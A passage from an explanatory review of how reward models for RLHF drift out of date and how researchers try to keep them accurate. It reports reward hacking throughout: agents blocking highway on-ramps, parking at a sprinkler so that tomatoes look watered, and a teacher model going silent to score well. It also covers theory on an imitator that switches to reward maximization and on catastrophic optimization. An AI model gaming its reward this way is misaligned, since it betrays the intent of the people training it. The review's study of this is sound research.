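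Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion offline labels, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as any run used. The projection fits each method's win rate with

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)⁻ᵇ,

where n is the number of labels, and *a* and *b* are fitted separately for each method. Here they are not the coefficients in Gao and colleagues' curves. The formula assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison.

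The projected 1,000-fold saving at a million labels is very sensitive to the fit. As the new method's labels increase 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, the matching number of offline labels grows 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion. This requires the exponent *b* to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The researchers measured the tenfold saving at 20,000 labels, and it already exceeds the two- to fivefold savings they cite from earlier work.

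The same simulated judge supplied the labels and scored the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have been scored as an improvement. The result shows how quickly a policy can learn to satisfy this judge, but real people may be less consistent.

Christiano and colleagues tried a similar selection rule in 2017, using the variance among three reward models, and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. They called the rule a crude approximation to choosing the most valuable label. The larger ensemble may partly explain the better result in 2026, but the tasks and training methods also differed.

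### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

Comparing an agent's outputs only with each other may not reveal an error in the reward model. If a policy writes only verse, for example, labelers never get to compare verse with prose. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, solve this by comparing the agent's outputs with those of a second "reference" policy, which can be weak as long as it behaves differently from the agent.

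Preference-based reward repair starts with a handwritten reward function, and a neural network learns a correction to add to it. In each round, the researchers train an agent on the corrected reward, sample the same number of trajectories from the agent and the reference policy, and compare each of the agent's trajectories with each of the reference policy's. They then refit the correction to all the comparisons so far.

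They tested the method on four tasks in which the written reward leads to bad behavior.

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | What the agent learns | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | Omits the political cost | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
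| Controlling self-driving cars on a highway | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that other cars can't merge | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Makes tomatoes look watered when the agent is at a sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

A wrong ranking can be corrected in two ways, and the choice affects what the agent tries next. Suppose there are three options.

| Option | Written reward | True reward |
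|---|---|---|
| A, the agent's choice | 10 | 0 |
| B, the reference policy's choice | 2 | 3 |
| C, not yet tried | 6 | 8 |

People prefer B to A. If the correction raises B's reward above 10, the agent will copy the reference policy. If it lowers A's reward below 2, the agent will try C, the best option. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore add a term to the usual preference loss to discourage changes to the preferred trajectory's reward, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the rejected one. Another term discourages correcting pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly.

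This rule works best when the written reward is wrong by being too high. Suppose a fourth option, D, had a true reward of 9 but a written reward of only 1. After the agent switched to C, people would prefer C to the reference policy's B. The reward would already rank C above B, so it would not be corrected again, and the agent would never try D. In tests with written rewards that were too low for some good behavior, the method still did better than the alternatives, but it needed more comparisons in the tomato task.

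After two updates, reward repair earned much more true reward than every alternative in three of the four tasks. On the highway, it matched a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons. The final agents did better than the reference policy in all four tasks. A reference policy with random parameters worked about as well as the original one. However, when the researchers replaced the written reward with a random network, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task, because the agent needed some initial information about the goal.

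The tomato task also shows how relabeling can fail when the labels compare an agent's trajectories only with each other. One alternative learned a correction from such pairs. The agent went straight to the sprinkler, passing a few tomatoes on the way. The labels favored trajectories that reached more of these tomatoes, so the correction raised their reward. But no trajectory explored the other half of the grid, so more labels only increased the reward for the same small area.

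In another test, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the comparisons with the reference policy but used half of each batch to compare the agent with itself. This worsened early results in the tomato and pandemic tasks and later results in the insulin task. In the pandemic task, the mixture eventually did better than the standard method, so comparing the agent with itself can still be useful.

The researchers also prove that the agent will be at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing between rounds. The proof assumes that the labels contain no errors, cover every relevant pair and reflect how far each trajectory falls short of the best behavior, and that the corrected reward fits all of them. By then the agent's behavior has been compared with the reference policy's, and the corrected reward could not rank the agent first if the labels favored the reference policy. The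 result guarantees little when the reference policy is weak, but the agents in the experiments did considerably better than it requires.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then ran a version of McKinney and colleagues' retraining test, using the finished rewards from the pandemic, insulin and highway tasks to train new agents with different random seeds. The new agents came close to the best achievable performance in all three tasks. When training ran longer than it had during reward repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the highway and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

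This is better than the results for most frozen reward models in the earlier experiments, but the test may also have been easier. During reward repair, agents in these three tasks started with the weights of a reference policy trained to imitate government decisions, an insulin controller or a model of human driving. The paper calls the retrained agents newly initialized but does not make clear whether they also started with these weights. If so, they did not start from scratch in the sense used here. Only agents in the tomato task started with random parameters during reward repair, and the retraining results do not include that task.

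All the labels in these experiments came from a program that knew the true reward. People would find some of the comparisons hard, because each pandemic label requires comparing two complete simulated epidemics. In the tomato task, performance fell when the researchers made the labels noisy enough that a pair previously labeled correctly 90% of the time was labeled correctly only 75% of the time.

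### What new labels cannot correct

People can judge a behavior only after the agent has produced it. Between updates, the policy trains on a fixed reward model and can exploit any error it finds. More frequent updates shorten this period but do not eliminate it. In an Atari game, a temporary drop in the score does no harm, but a physical robot could damage something before the next update, and a chatbot could give its users bad advice.

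Collecting new labels also requires people to keep working throughout training. This cost little for Christiano and colleagues, who estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computation. But their contractors watched only short clips, and long written answers take more time to judge. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds of labeling as effective but expensive and time-consuming.

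New labels help only if people can recognize what is wrong with the new behavior. In the Atari game Qbert, Christiano and colleagues' agent never learned to complete the first level from human labels, possibly because the short clips were confusing. When contractors could not compare two clips, the researchers left the pair out of the data. Behavior that nobody understands may stay unlabeled, even if the agent produces it often.

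It is worse if people confidently choose the wrong output. Retraining then increases the reward for the mistake, and each further round adds more labels that favor it. An uncertainty penalty would no longer help, because the reward model now has plenty of labels for this behavior. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as AI systems produce more complex responses. They suggest an AI system could explain why one response is better, so a person only has to check the explanation.

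Relabeling also depends on variety in the policy's outputs. If two responses are identical, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a probability of 50% whatever the reward model's parameters are, so the label contains no information about the reward. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs more alike. Bai and colleagues were concerned that this would limit their data, so they had crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy from different stages of training. Asghari and colleagues sampled each token from the five most likely when collecting labels, but used only the most likely token when testing the policy.

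Even a varied policy provides evidence only about what it does, as Zhao and colleagues note in their survey of language-model training. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) criticizes ordinary online sampling for relying entirely on the policy's own randomness. Choosing the most informative of 16 responses makes better use of this randomness, but the choice is still limited to responses the policy writes.

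Retraining may even strengthen an error. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that each output affects the policy's reward twice. It earns a score now, and it becomes training data for the next reward model. Taking both effects into account, the policy should maximize

learned reward + expected change in the policy's average learned reward if the reward model also trains on this output.

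The second term is usually negative for an overrated output that resembles the policy's other outputs, because an accurate label would lower the scores of all of them. Including the term in training would therefore discourage such outputs. Standard training ignores it, so the policy produces more of the overrated outputs, and the next reward model is trained mainly on them. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. In their experiments with small networks, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. In a test with a language model of about 1 billion parameters, adding an approximation of the missing term gave better responses than repeated rounds without it.

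Their analysis assumes that the reward model trains only on the current policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues' reward models were a hundred times smaller than the gold model, yet they became more reliable over four rounds, and were most reliable when the researchers kept all the earlier comparisons. Older labels probably reduce the risk of collapse, because the reward model must still fit people's judgments of behavior the policy no longer produces.

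## Adapting the reward model without new human labels

Collecting new labels is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to keep a reward model accurate using the comparisons people have already made. Developers can give more weight to the old comparisons that are still relevant. They can also sample as many of the policy's current outputs as they like. Even without labels, these outputs show where the reward model now needs to be accurate.

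### Importance weighting

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over pairs of outputs from the base policy π₀. Importance weighting uses the same pairs to estimate the average loss over pairs from the current policy π:

average loss over pairs from π = average of w(A) · w(B) · loss(A, B) over pairs from π₀.

Here w is the density ratio. The weight of a comparison is the product of two ratios because the policy generates the two responses independently. The probability of the prompt and the probability that a person prefers A to B are the same under both policies, so they cancel.

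Suppose the current policy produces only the better half of the base policy's answers, in the same relative proportions. Each of these answers has a density ratio of 2. A comparison between two of them gets a weight of 4, and every other comparison gets a weight of 0, so three quarters of the labels have no effect.

With larger shifts, every pair in the data may get a weight of zero. Suppose verse made up one in 1,000 of the base policy's answers, and the new policy writes only verse. A comparison between two answers in verse then gets a weight of a million, but a collection of 90,000 random pairs has only about a 9% chance of containing one. The roughly 180 pairs that compare verse with prose all get a weight of zero, although they are the only ones that could reveal that the reward model overrates verse. Fresh labels on the policy's own outputs, which importance weighting imitates, would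 miss this error too, because they would only compare verse with verse.

### Why a simple model needs refitting

Ackermann and colleagues argue that weighting can help even with unlimited labels. If a reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly, training it without weights gives the best fit for the base policy's outputs. With the right weights, the model instead approaches the best fit for the current policy's outputs.

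In the earlier example, the best straight line for x² between 0 and 1 is off by up to 1/6. If the policy now stays between 0.5 and 1, refitting to the existing data in that range gives about 1.5x − 0.54, which is off by at most 1/24 there. But at x = 3 the new line gives about 4 when the true value is 9, and reweighting can't fix this because the old data has no points near 3.

The argument depends on the model being too simple to match people's preferences everywhere. If some setting of the parameters did match them everywhere, that setting would be best for both policies, and weighting would not help if data were unlimited.

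Weighting also has a drawback when data is limited. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on how far the refitted model falls short of the best one for the current policy. The bound is proportional to the largest weight and shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. If it shrinks as the inverse square root of that number, as is typical, offsetting a doubling of the largest weight takes four times as many comparisons.

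The researchers first tested the idea on a toy problem in which an action is a point in a square and the true reward is a wavy surface. The reward model had only four hidden units, so it could not fit the whole surface. With one frozen reward model, the policy's true reward rose and then fell. When they refitted the model with exact importance weights every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best one after three rounds.

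### Results on summaries and assistant answers

Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation for a language model. Ackermann and colleagues instead train the policy on 100,000 samples, reweight the old comparisons, refit the reward model to them, and repeat. At each refit, they set the KL penalty to measure distance from the current policy instead of the base policy, because the refitted reward model should be accurate near the current policy. They also reset the optimizer and the value network, which predicts the reward the policy will get.

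An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled about 278,000 pairs and judged the final policies. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's output to the dataset's reference response. The last column gives the results for two refits of the reward model.

| Policy and task | PPO | With refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, Reddit summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
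| Pythia 6.9B, Reddit summaries (GRPO instead of PPO) | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Reddit summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, assistant answers | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, assistant answers | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and the others are single runs. The 28-point gap for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy probably reflects a bad PPO run, since PPO did better with the smaller Pythia model and DPO reached 64.8% with the larger one. Refitting helped in every row, though by only about 3 points on assistant answers. It also raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeler and judge. The two refits added about 19% to the training time.

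### What produced the gain

The researchers also tested the other two changes separately, in single runs on summaries with Pythia 1B.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, one refit | 68.6% |
| Full method, two refits | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The refitted reward models and the resets together produced the other 4.2. That is a small difference for single runs, since the standard deviation across the three seeds in the main experiment was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the full method.

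Even if refitting did help, the weights may not be the reason. Exact weights vary enormously for long responses, so the researchers flattened them by raising each ratio to the power of 0.001. This turns a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ into e⁰·¹, or about 1.1. In the main experiments, they also capped every ratio at 10 before flattening, so no weight could exceed about 1.002. They set no lower limit, but a pair that the current policy is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to produce still kept about 90% of its weight. The refitted model therefore trained on nearly the same objective as the original.

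Ackermann and colleagues describe the flattened weight as roughly the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. For a pair of 106-token responses, the geometric mean would require an exponent of about 0.005, so their weights are flatter than that. They also tried larger exponents, without the cap and with one refit. The win rates were 74.3% for 0.001, 70.0% for 0.003, 74.3% for 0.01 and 72.2% for 0.03. These results show no trend, even though the weights differ far more at the largest exponent, which turns e¹⁰⁰ into about 20.

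Retraining the reward model could help even without importance weighting. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds make partly different errors. If the policy has begun to exploit an error that the retrained model does not share, training against the retrained model will correct the policy. A control run that retrained the reward model with equal weights would separate this effect from that of importance weighting, but the importance-weighting paper does not include one.

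Research on other neural networks gives another reason to doubt importance weighting. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect a network early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can fit every training label. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that this also held for transformers, the kind of network used in language models. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theoretical explanation. Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the fading to the logistic and cross-entropy losses, not the size of the network. The Bradley-Terry loss is a logistic loss. However, a reward model trained briefly on noisy human labels would not fit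 all of them, so the weights might keep more of their effect.

The experiments are good evidence that the whole procedure beats ordinary PPO when a gold model scores the outputs, but weak evidence that importance weighting causes the improvement. The toy problem, which uses exact importance weights and a tiny network, remains the clearest support for the theory.

### Making old and new outputs look alike

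Domain adaptation uses unlabeled outputs from the new distribution. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, apply it to reward models with a method called DIAL. They attach two small networks to one language model: an ordinary reward head, which learns from the labeled comparisons, and a critic, which learns to tell labeled outputs from unlabeled ones from their embeddings. They train the language model to make the two sets of embeddings hard to tell apart, so that what the reward head learns from the old outputs also applies to the new ones.

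Most of their tests changed the prompts or the language instead of the policy. Adaptation raised the average accuracy of a reward model trained on English comparisons from 62.1% to 66.1% on Korean, Thai and Chinese versions. With only ten labeled safety comparisons and 130,000 unlabeled examples, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. Transfer from short fragments of student arguments to whole essays was much harder. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.56, but a model trained on labeled essays reached 0.86.

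One experiment adapted the reward model while the policy was changing. The task was to decide which of 227 sensitive-sounding questions to answer and which to refuse. "How do I kill a Python process", for example, is harmless. After each pass of PPO, the researchers sampled one new response per prompt and adapted the reward model to these responses. On average over three seeds, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out questions than it did with a frozen reward model. This is encouraging, but the task is small and has essentially two kinds of answer, and the comparisons can cover both.

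Unlabeled data can sometimes eliminate a wrong rule. In another test, the reward model had to choose the odd one out of five foods. If every labeled list contains four fruits and one other food, "choose whatever isn't a fruit" fits the labels perfectly but fails on lists of vegetables. Across all combinations of food types, DIAL raised accuracy on the new lists from 32% to 56%, compared with 20% for guessing.

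But matching can also transfer the wrong preference, as Wu and Choudhury acknowledge. Suppose each labeled list contains four fruits and a vegetable, and each new list contains four vegetables and a fruit. The model can make fruits and vegetables look alike across the two sets and still keep the rule "not a fruit".

An optimized policy poses a similar problem. Half of the responses in the comparisons are winners and half are losers. If the policy now writes only bad answers of an unfamiliar kind, matching their embeddings to the old ones pushes about half of them to look like winners, so the scores can be wrong even when the embeddings match perfectly.

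### Using the policy's internal activations

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce R2M, a method that feeds the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal activations the policy computes as it processes a response. They had found that responses with the same preference label tend to have more similar hidden states, especially in the deeper layers. At every training step, R2M updates only the small part of the reward model that combines the policy's activations with the reward model's own and produces the score.

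R2M labels its training data using the reward model's own scores, treating the highest-scoring response in each group as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. A second loss term widens the differences between scores. The table shows results for two policies trained with RLOO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The assistant results are corrected for length and come from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as judge.

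| Reward model | Llama 3 8B, assistant answers | Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring head updated, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The hidden states helped only after the reward model had learned to use them. Replacing them with random noise lowered the assistant result to 25.4%, so they seem to carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6% after training with the Llama policy.

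The policy also moved further from its starting point and earned higher learned rewards. Huang, Xia and colleagues take this as a sign of more effective training, but both changes also occur in overoptimization. The win rates are better evidence, though they depend on an automatic judge. Letting the policy's own activations influence its reward is also risky, since training could favor activations that raise the score without improving the text.

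### Labels from the reward model itself

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, try to make self-generated labels more reliable. Their method, SAVE, trains part of the reward model to predict the average score of the current policy's responses to a prompt. It labels responses that score well above this prediction as good and those that score well below it as bad, and leaves out the rest. Training then pushes the scores of the two groups further apart.

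Predicting the average score prevents some false comparisons. In one example, the policy gave two equally correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which scored 7.47 and 7.72. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers would teach the reward model that the second phrase is better. SAVE labeled both answers as good because they scored above its predicted average of 5.38.

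The researchers tested a 3-billion-parameter reward model on six benchmarks, using responses from a 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original reward model | 76.0% |
| More training on existing comparisons | 76.4% |
| Highest against lowest score | 76.1% |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |
| SAVE with the group's actual average instead of a predicted one | 68.6% |

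The gain is small, and a seemingly minor change to how the method creates labels turned it into a loss of more than 7 points. The benchmarks use fixed responses, so they do not test whether the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own outputs.

A new policy trained on the improved reward model gives some evidence of how well that model works for training. The policy won 54.2% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 51.7% for a policy trained on the original reward model and 53.3% for the policy that had trained alongside SAVE. This experiment resembles the retraining test, but the new policy started from the same pretrained chatbot as the others, not from random parameters. Wang and colleagues also retested R2M and found smaller gains than its developers had. With the same 4-billion-parameter policy, R2M raised the win rate from 51.7% to only 52.0%.

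These gains need some explanation, because labels that a reward model gives itself contain no new judgment. Suppose it gives response A a probability p of beating response B. If developers draw the label at random from this probability, an update raises A's relative score in proportion to 1 − p with probability p, and lowers it in proportion to p with probability 1 − p. The average change is

p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0.

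If a reward model labels its own training pairs and always marks the higher-scoring response as the winner, every update on a pair widens the gap between the two scores. A model that overrates verse by 5 points would usually label verse as the winner, and training on those labels would make it overrate verse more.

Self-labeling can still help indirectly. Widening the score gap between answers that the model already ranks correctly may strengthen its reliance on a general feature, such as factual accuracy, which then corrects its ranking of other answers. Whether this benefit outweighs the reinforced errors depends on how accurate the reward model was initially. Wang and colleagues' theory assumes that their training loss rises as the policy reaches outputs with larger reward errors. A confident error can break this assumption, because the model's own labels repeat the error and the loss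 stays low.

Other kinds of self-labeling have a similar weakness. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that samples ten replies to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and treats a reply from the largest group as the winner. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it reached 57.1%, below ordinary PPO's 62.9%, though its results varied widely between seeds. A policy that has learned to exploit the reward model may repeat the same bad answer many times, and this method would then label it the winner. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to look for outputs with unusually high rewards but weak independent support, and to test policies on measures other than the reward model that trained them.

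### Behavior that nobody has compared

All of these methods depend on old judgments that still apply to the new behavior. If people have compared short, accurate answers with long, inaccurate ones, weighting can make those comparisons count for more. But in the earlier example, where every longer answer is also more accurate, no weighting can show whether people valued length or accuracy. The current policy's outputs can show that long, inaccurate answers have become common, but not what people think of them.

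Importance weighting also requires the probability that the original policy gave to each labeled response. Developers may not have this probability for responses written by people or by another company's model. When a reward model is trained alongside an agent, its comparisons come from many versions of that agent, so developers would need saved copies of those versions to calculate the weights.

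For an agent trained from scratch, the weights are often useless even when developers can calculate them. The agent that writes 100 random tokens is equally likely to produce any string of that length, so the weight of a comparison between two such strings depends only on how likely the base policy was to write them. If the base policy was a billion times less likely to write one pair than another, the first pair gets a billion times the weight. Nearly all the weight therefore falls on the few comparisons that the base policy was least likely to write. Flattening the weights with an exponent of 0.001 reduces that factor of a billion to 1.02, but the weights are then so close to equal that retraining produces almost the original reward model.

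The weights can also be undefined. If the labeled data come from a skilled controller, a simulated robot that starts with random movements may make some that the controller never would. The density ratio for such a movement has a zero denominator, and the labeled data contain no example of it to weight.

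## Does reward learning depend on a human-like starting policy?

Reward models have worked best with language models that already wrote like people. In the retraining experiments, some agents that started from random parameters did badly on finished reward models. One explanation is that reward learning works only when the policy starts out human-like and stays close to its starting point. The argument has five premises:

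1. Human labels cover behavior close to that of the policy that produced the labeled outputs.
2. For other behavior, the labels do not determine the scores.
3. An agent that starts from scratch, or that trains hard against the reward model, reaches such behavior.
4. Training favors the errors that raise the score.
5. Corrections come too late, or people cannot judge the behavior well enough to make them.

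These premises all concern distance from the labeled outputs, not whether behavior is human-like. For language models, those outputs usually come from a policy that imitates people. The conclusion is weaker than it first appears if labels can cover other behavior, or if new labels can be collected as the agent changes.

### Labels for behavior the agent has not tried

Leike and colleagues agree that a reward model trained on one kind of behavior may be useless for another. They want reward models to be accurate off-policy (on states the agent has never visited), but write that a principled solution is unclear. They dispute premise 1, however, because people can also judge behavior that the agent has not produced.

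One option is to show people hypothetical events made by a generative model. That model would also have to extrapolate, so its videos could omit important details or make no sense. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest that people could describe bad outcomes in words, much as stories teach listeners about dangers they have never faced. Existing films are another source, and Leike and colleagues estimate that labeling all 500,000 hours of feature films in a large online database would cost about $50 million.

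An agent that plans ahead could also have the reward model score imagined outcomes before it acts, and people could label some of those outcomes. The agent could then learn to avoid a bad outcome without first causing it. But planning is a form of optimization. An agent that imagines 10,000 futures and pursues the one with the highest score is doing best-of-10,000 sampling, so it will tend to choose futures that the reward model overrates.

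Developers can look for such errors by training agents to find weaknesses in the reward model and adding the failures to the labeled data. Leike and colleagues warn that this could require an impractical number of labels. These methods extend the labels beyond the agent's own behavior, but only to situations that a person or program selected.

### What the reward model knows before it sees a label

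Premise 2 does not account for pretraining. An agent can start from random parameters while its reward model starts as a language model pretrained on a lot of text about what people approve of. The robots trained with SOLE-R1, for example, began with random actions, but their reward model was already pretrained.

Leike and colleagues suggest that alignment may be easier for agents that have already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, because people could then convey what they want with less feedback. The same reasoning applies to a reward model. Suppose a pretrained network already represents 1,000 qualities that might explain people's choices. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, so ten well-chosen comparisons could identify the right quality if people answered without error. The network could then use that quality to score behavior nobody had compared.

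If length and accuracy always go together in the comparisons, the labels can't show which one to reward. Pretraining may favor accuracy, but doesn't guarantee it. Leike and colleagues point out that many networks extrapolate linearly far from their training data, so an extreme input could get an enormous positive or negative score. Robots learned to exploit even GPT-5 and the Gemini models, despite those models' broad knowledge. Pretrained knowledge extends the range in which scores are reliable, but an agent can still leave that range.

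### Labels that follow the agent

The agents that Christiano and colleagues trained are the clearest counterexample to premise 3. They started from random parameters but stayed close to the labeled data because people kept labeling new behavior during training. The simulated backflip took about 900 pieces of human feedback, according to DeepMind (2017), whose researchers took part in the work.

Continued labeling corrects overrated behaviors more reliably than underrated ones. Casper and colleagues point out that overrated features become more common in the feedback data, while underrated ones disappear. People can therefore correct an overrated behavior, such as the robot's sliding in the earlier example. But if the reward model underrates a promising way of running, the robot stops trying it, so people never see it and can't correct the error. Such an error usually only reduces performance,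 but it can last indefinitely.

### A human-like start under strong optimization

A language model that starts by imitating people can also stop behaving like them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* with Mixtral, an openly available pretrained language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the original Mixtral played the student. The teacher's reward was based on how positive the student's replies sounded, as rated by a small classifier. They designed the agent to keep its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation below a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats.

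With 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the beginning. Once the transcript contained a few silences, Mixtral predicted more of them, so the agent could stay silent with little further divergence. GPT-3.5 rated the original Mixtral's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

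The reward was crude because the classifier wasn't trained to judge teaching. The experiment therefore shows what a KL limit fails to prevent when the reward is poor. It doesn't measure how often a good reward model would fail.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a result about an idealized imitator, which weighs every possible program that could explain people's past actions and gives shorter programs more weight. Compare two such programs:

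- Imitate people.
- Imitate people until an event that has never happened before, then maximize the reward.

Both programs make the same predictions until the event occurs, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it has 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the first. An agent can then switch to maximizing the reward after the event with a KL divergence of about 14 nats from the starting policy. More human data increases this divergence only indirectly, by making simple events that have never happened harder to find. Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect grows extremely slowly.

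Real language models are not ideal imitators, and the experiment did not test every step of the theory. But in the experiment, an agent did make a simple, unlikely behavior permanent with only a small increase in KL divergence.

The danger comes from optimizing the learned reward rather than from imitating people. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced AI systems that only imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. But Casper and colleagues call a model pretrained on web text a convenient starting point rather than a principled one, and the starting policy has faults too. For example, if the base policy's confident answers are usually correct, the reward model learns to reward confidence, and training then makes the policy's answers more confident.

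### Errors the agent cannot reach

Premise 4 needs a qualification, because many errors in a reward model are harmless. Leike and colleagues note that an agent can only give the reward model images that it produces through its actions. A pattern of pixels that earns a huge score is therefore harmless if no sequence of actions creates it. Overrating a behavior is also harmless if good behavior still scores higher.

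This protection weakens as agents improve. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which reward hacking became more likely as agents became more capable. A robot needs skill, for example, to place its gripper exactly where it appears on camera to be grasping an object.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines the extreme case of an agent that can find the best policy for any reward it is given. In the paper's model, a designer has a true reward for each possible outcome, where an outcome is everything the agent will observe. The agent receives only an approximation of this reward, learns how its environment works, and then chooses the policy with the highest expected approximate reward.

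To define a catastrophe, they compare two agents that know nothing about the designer's wishes:

- An agent with an **uninformed policy** also knows nothing about its environment. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies still. The best average true reward of such a policy is V₀.
- An agent with an **uninformed reward function** knows its environment and optimizes an arbitrary goal. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to maximize the output of a random network. The best average true reward from such a goal is V₁, with a standard deviation of σ.

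Marklund and colleagues consider cases in which V₁ is close to zero and V₀ is much higher. They set a safety threshold V between V₁ + σ/2 and V₀, and call an average true reward below it catastrophic. To avoid catastrophe, the approximate reward must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) · KL( V ‖ V₁ + σ/2 ).

The KL divergence here compares two coins that land heads with the two probabilities shown. A capable agent would bring about each outcome with some probability, averaged over all the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these averages. When p is small, the designer has to identify many good outcomes, because any one of them will probably be unavailable.

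Suppose V is 0.5 and V₁ + σ/2 is 0.001, so the KL divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million for even the most attainable outcome, the reward needs at least 4 million bits. That would take at least 4 million comparisons if comparisons were the only source of information.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real number to be far larger. For an AI system that maintains software, they suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that a designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But their analysis implies that identifying some safe outcome takes much less information than describing one in full. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, identifying one takes about 40 bits, and it would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

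### Does the theorem apply to learned reward models?

Marklund and colleagues intend the theorem to cover reward models trained on human comparisons. Such models meet its assumptions only in part.

| Assumption | Learned reward model |
|---|---|
| The reward depends only on outcomes | Fits a model that scores the results of a robot's actions, but not clearly one that scores a chatbot's answer, which is itself the action |
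| The reward contains no information about the environment beyond what the designer's wishes imply | Often fails, because the comparisons show behavior in that environment |
| The designer fixes the reward in advance | Holds for a frozen reward model, but not with online relabeling |
| The true rewards of different outcomes are independent | Fails, because similar outcomes usually have similar value |
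| The agent finds the best policy for its reward | Fails for current agents, but becomes more accurate as they improve |

The independence assumption matters most, because it means learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. In this version, p refers to the most attainable group. They argue that this kind of generalization is unlikely to help, because p stays the same if all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable in any given environment.

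That condition excludes some useful groups. One is the set of all outcomes in which the agent stays idle and life goes on as before. These outcomes differ between environments, but an agent could bring about one of them in almost any environment. For this group p is close to 1, and the bound in the example falls from 4 million bits to about 4. A bound that low no longer shows that safety is out of reach, though it doesn't prove that the reward is safe.

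Pretraining can also supply much of the required information. If the choice of pairs does not depend on people's preferences, each comparison gives at most one bit of information about those preferences, so 300,000 comparisons give at most 37.5 kilobytes. A pretraining collection of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, is 60 terabytes. Most of that text has nothing to do with what people want, but even if only a tiny fraction did, it would contain more information about preferences than the comparisons.

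Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however few bits the designer provides, some combination of approximate reward and KL penalty strength lets the agent do better than V₀. This holds as long as some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The proof does not show how to find that combination. The penalty keeps the agent close to uninformed policies, which need not resemble human behavior. In this model, the protection comes from limiting optimization, so a human-like start is not necessary.

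### Two views of agents without an imitation prior

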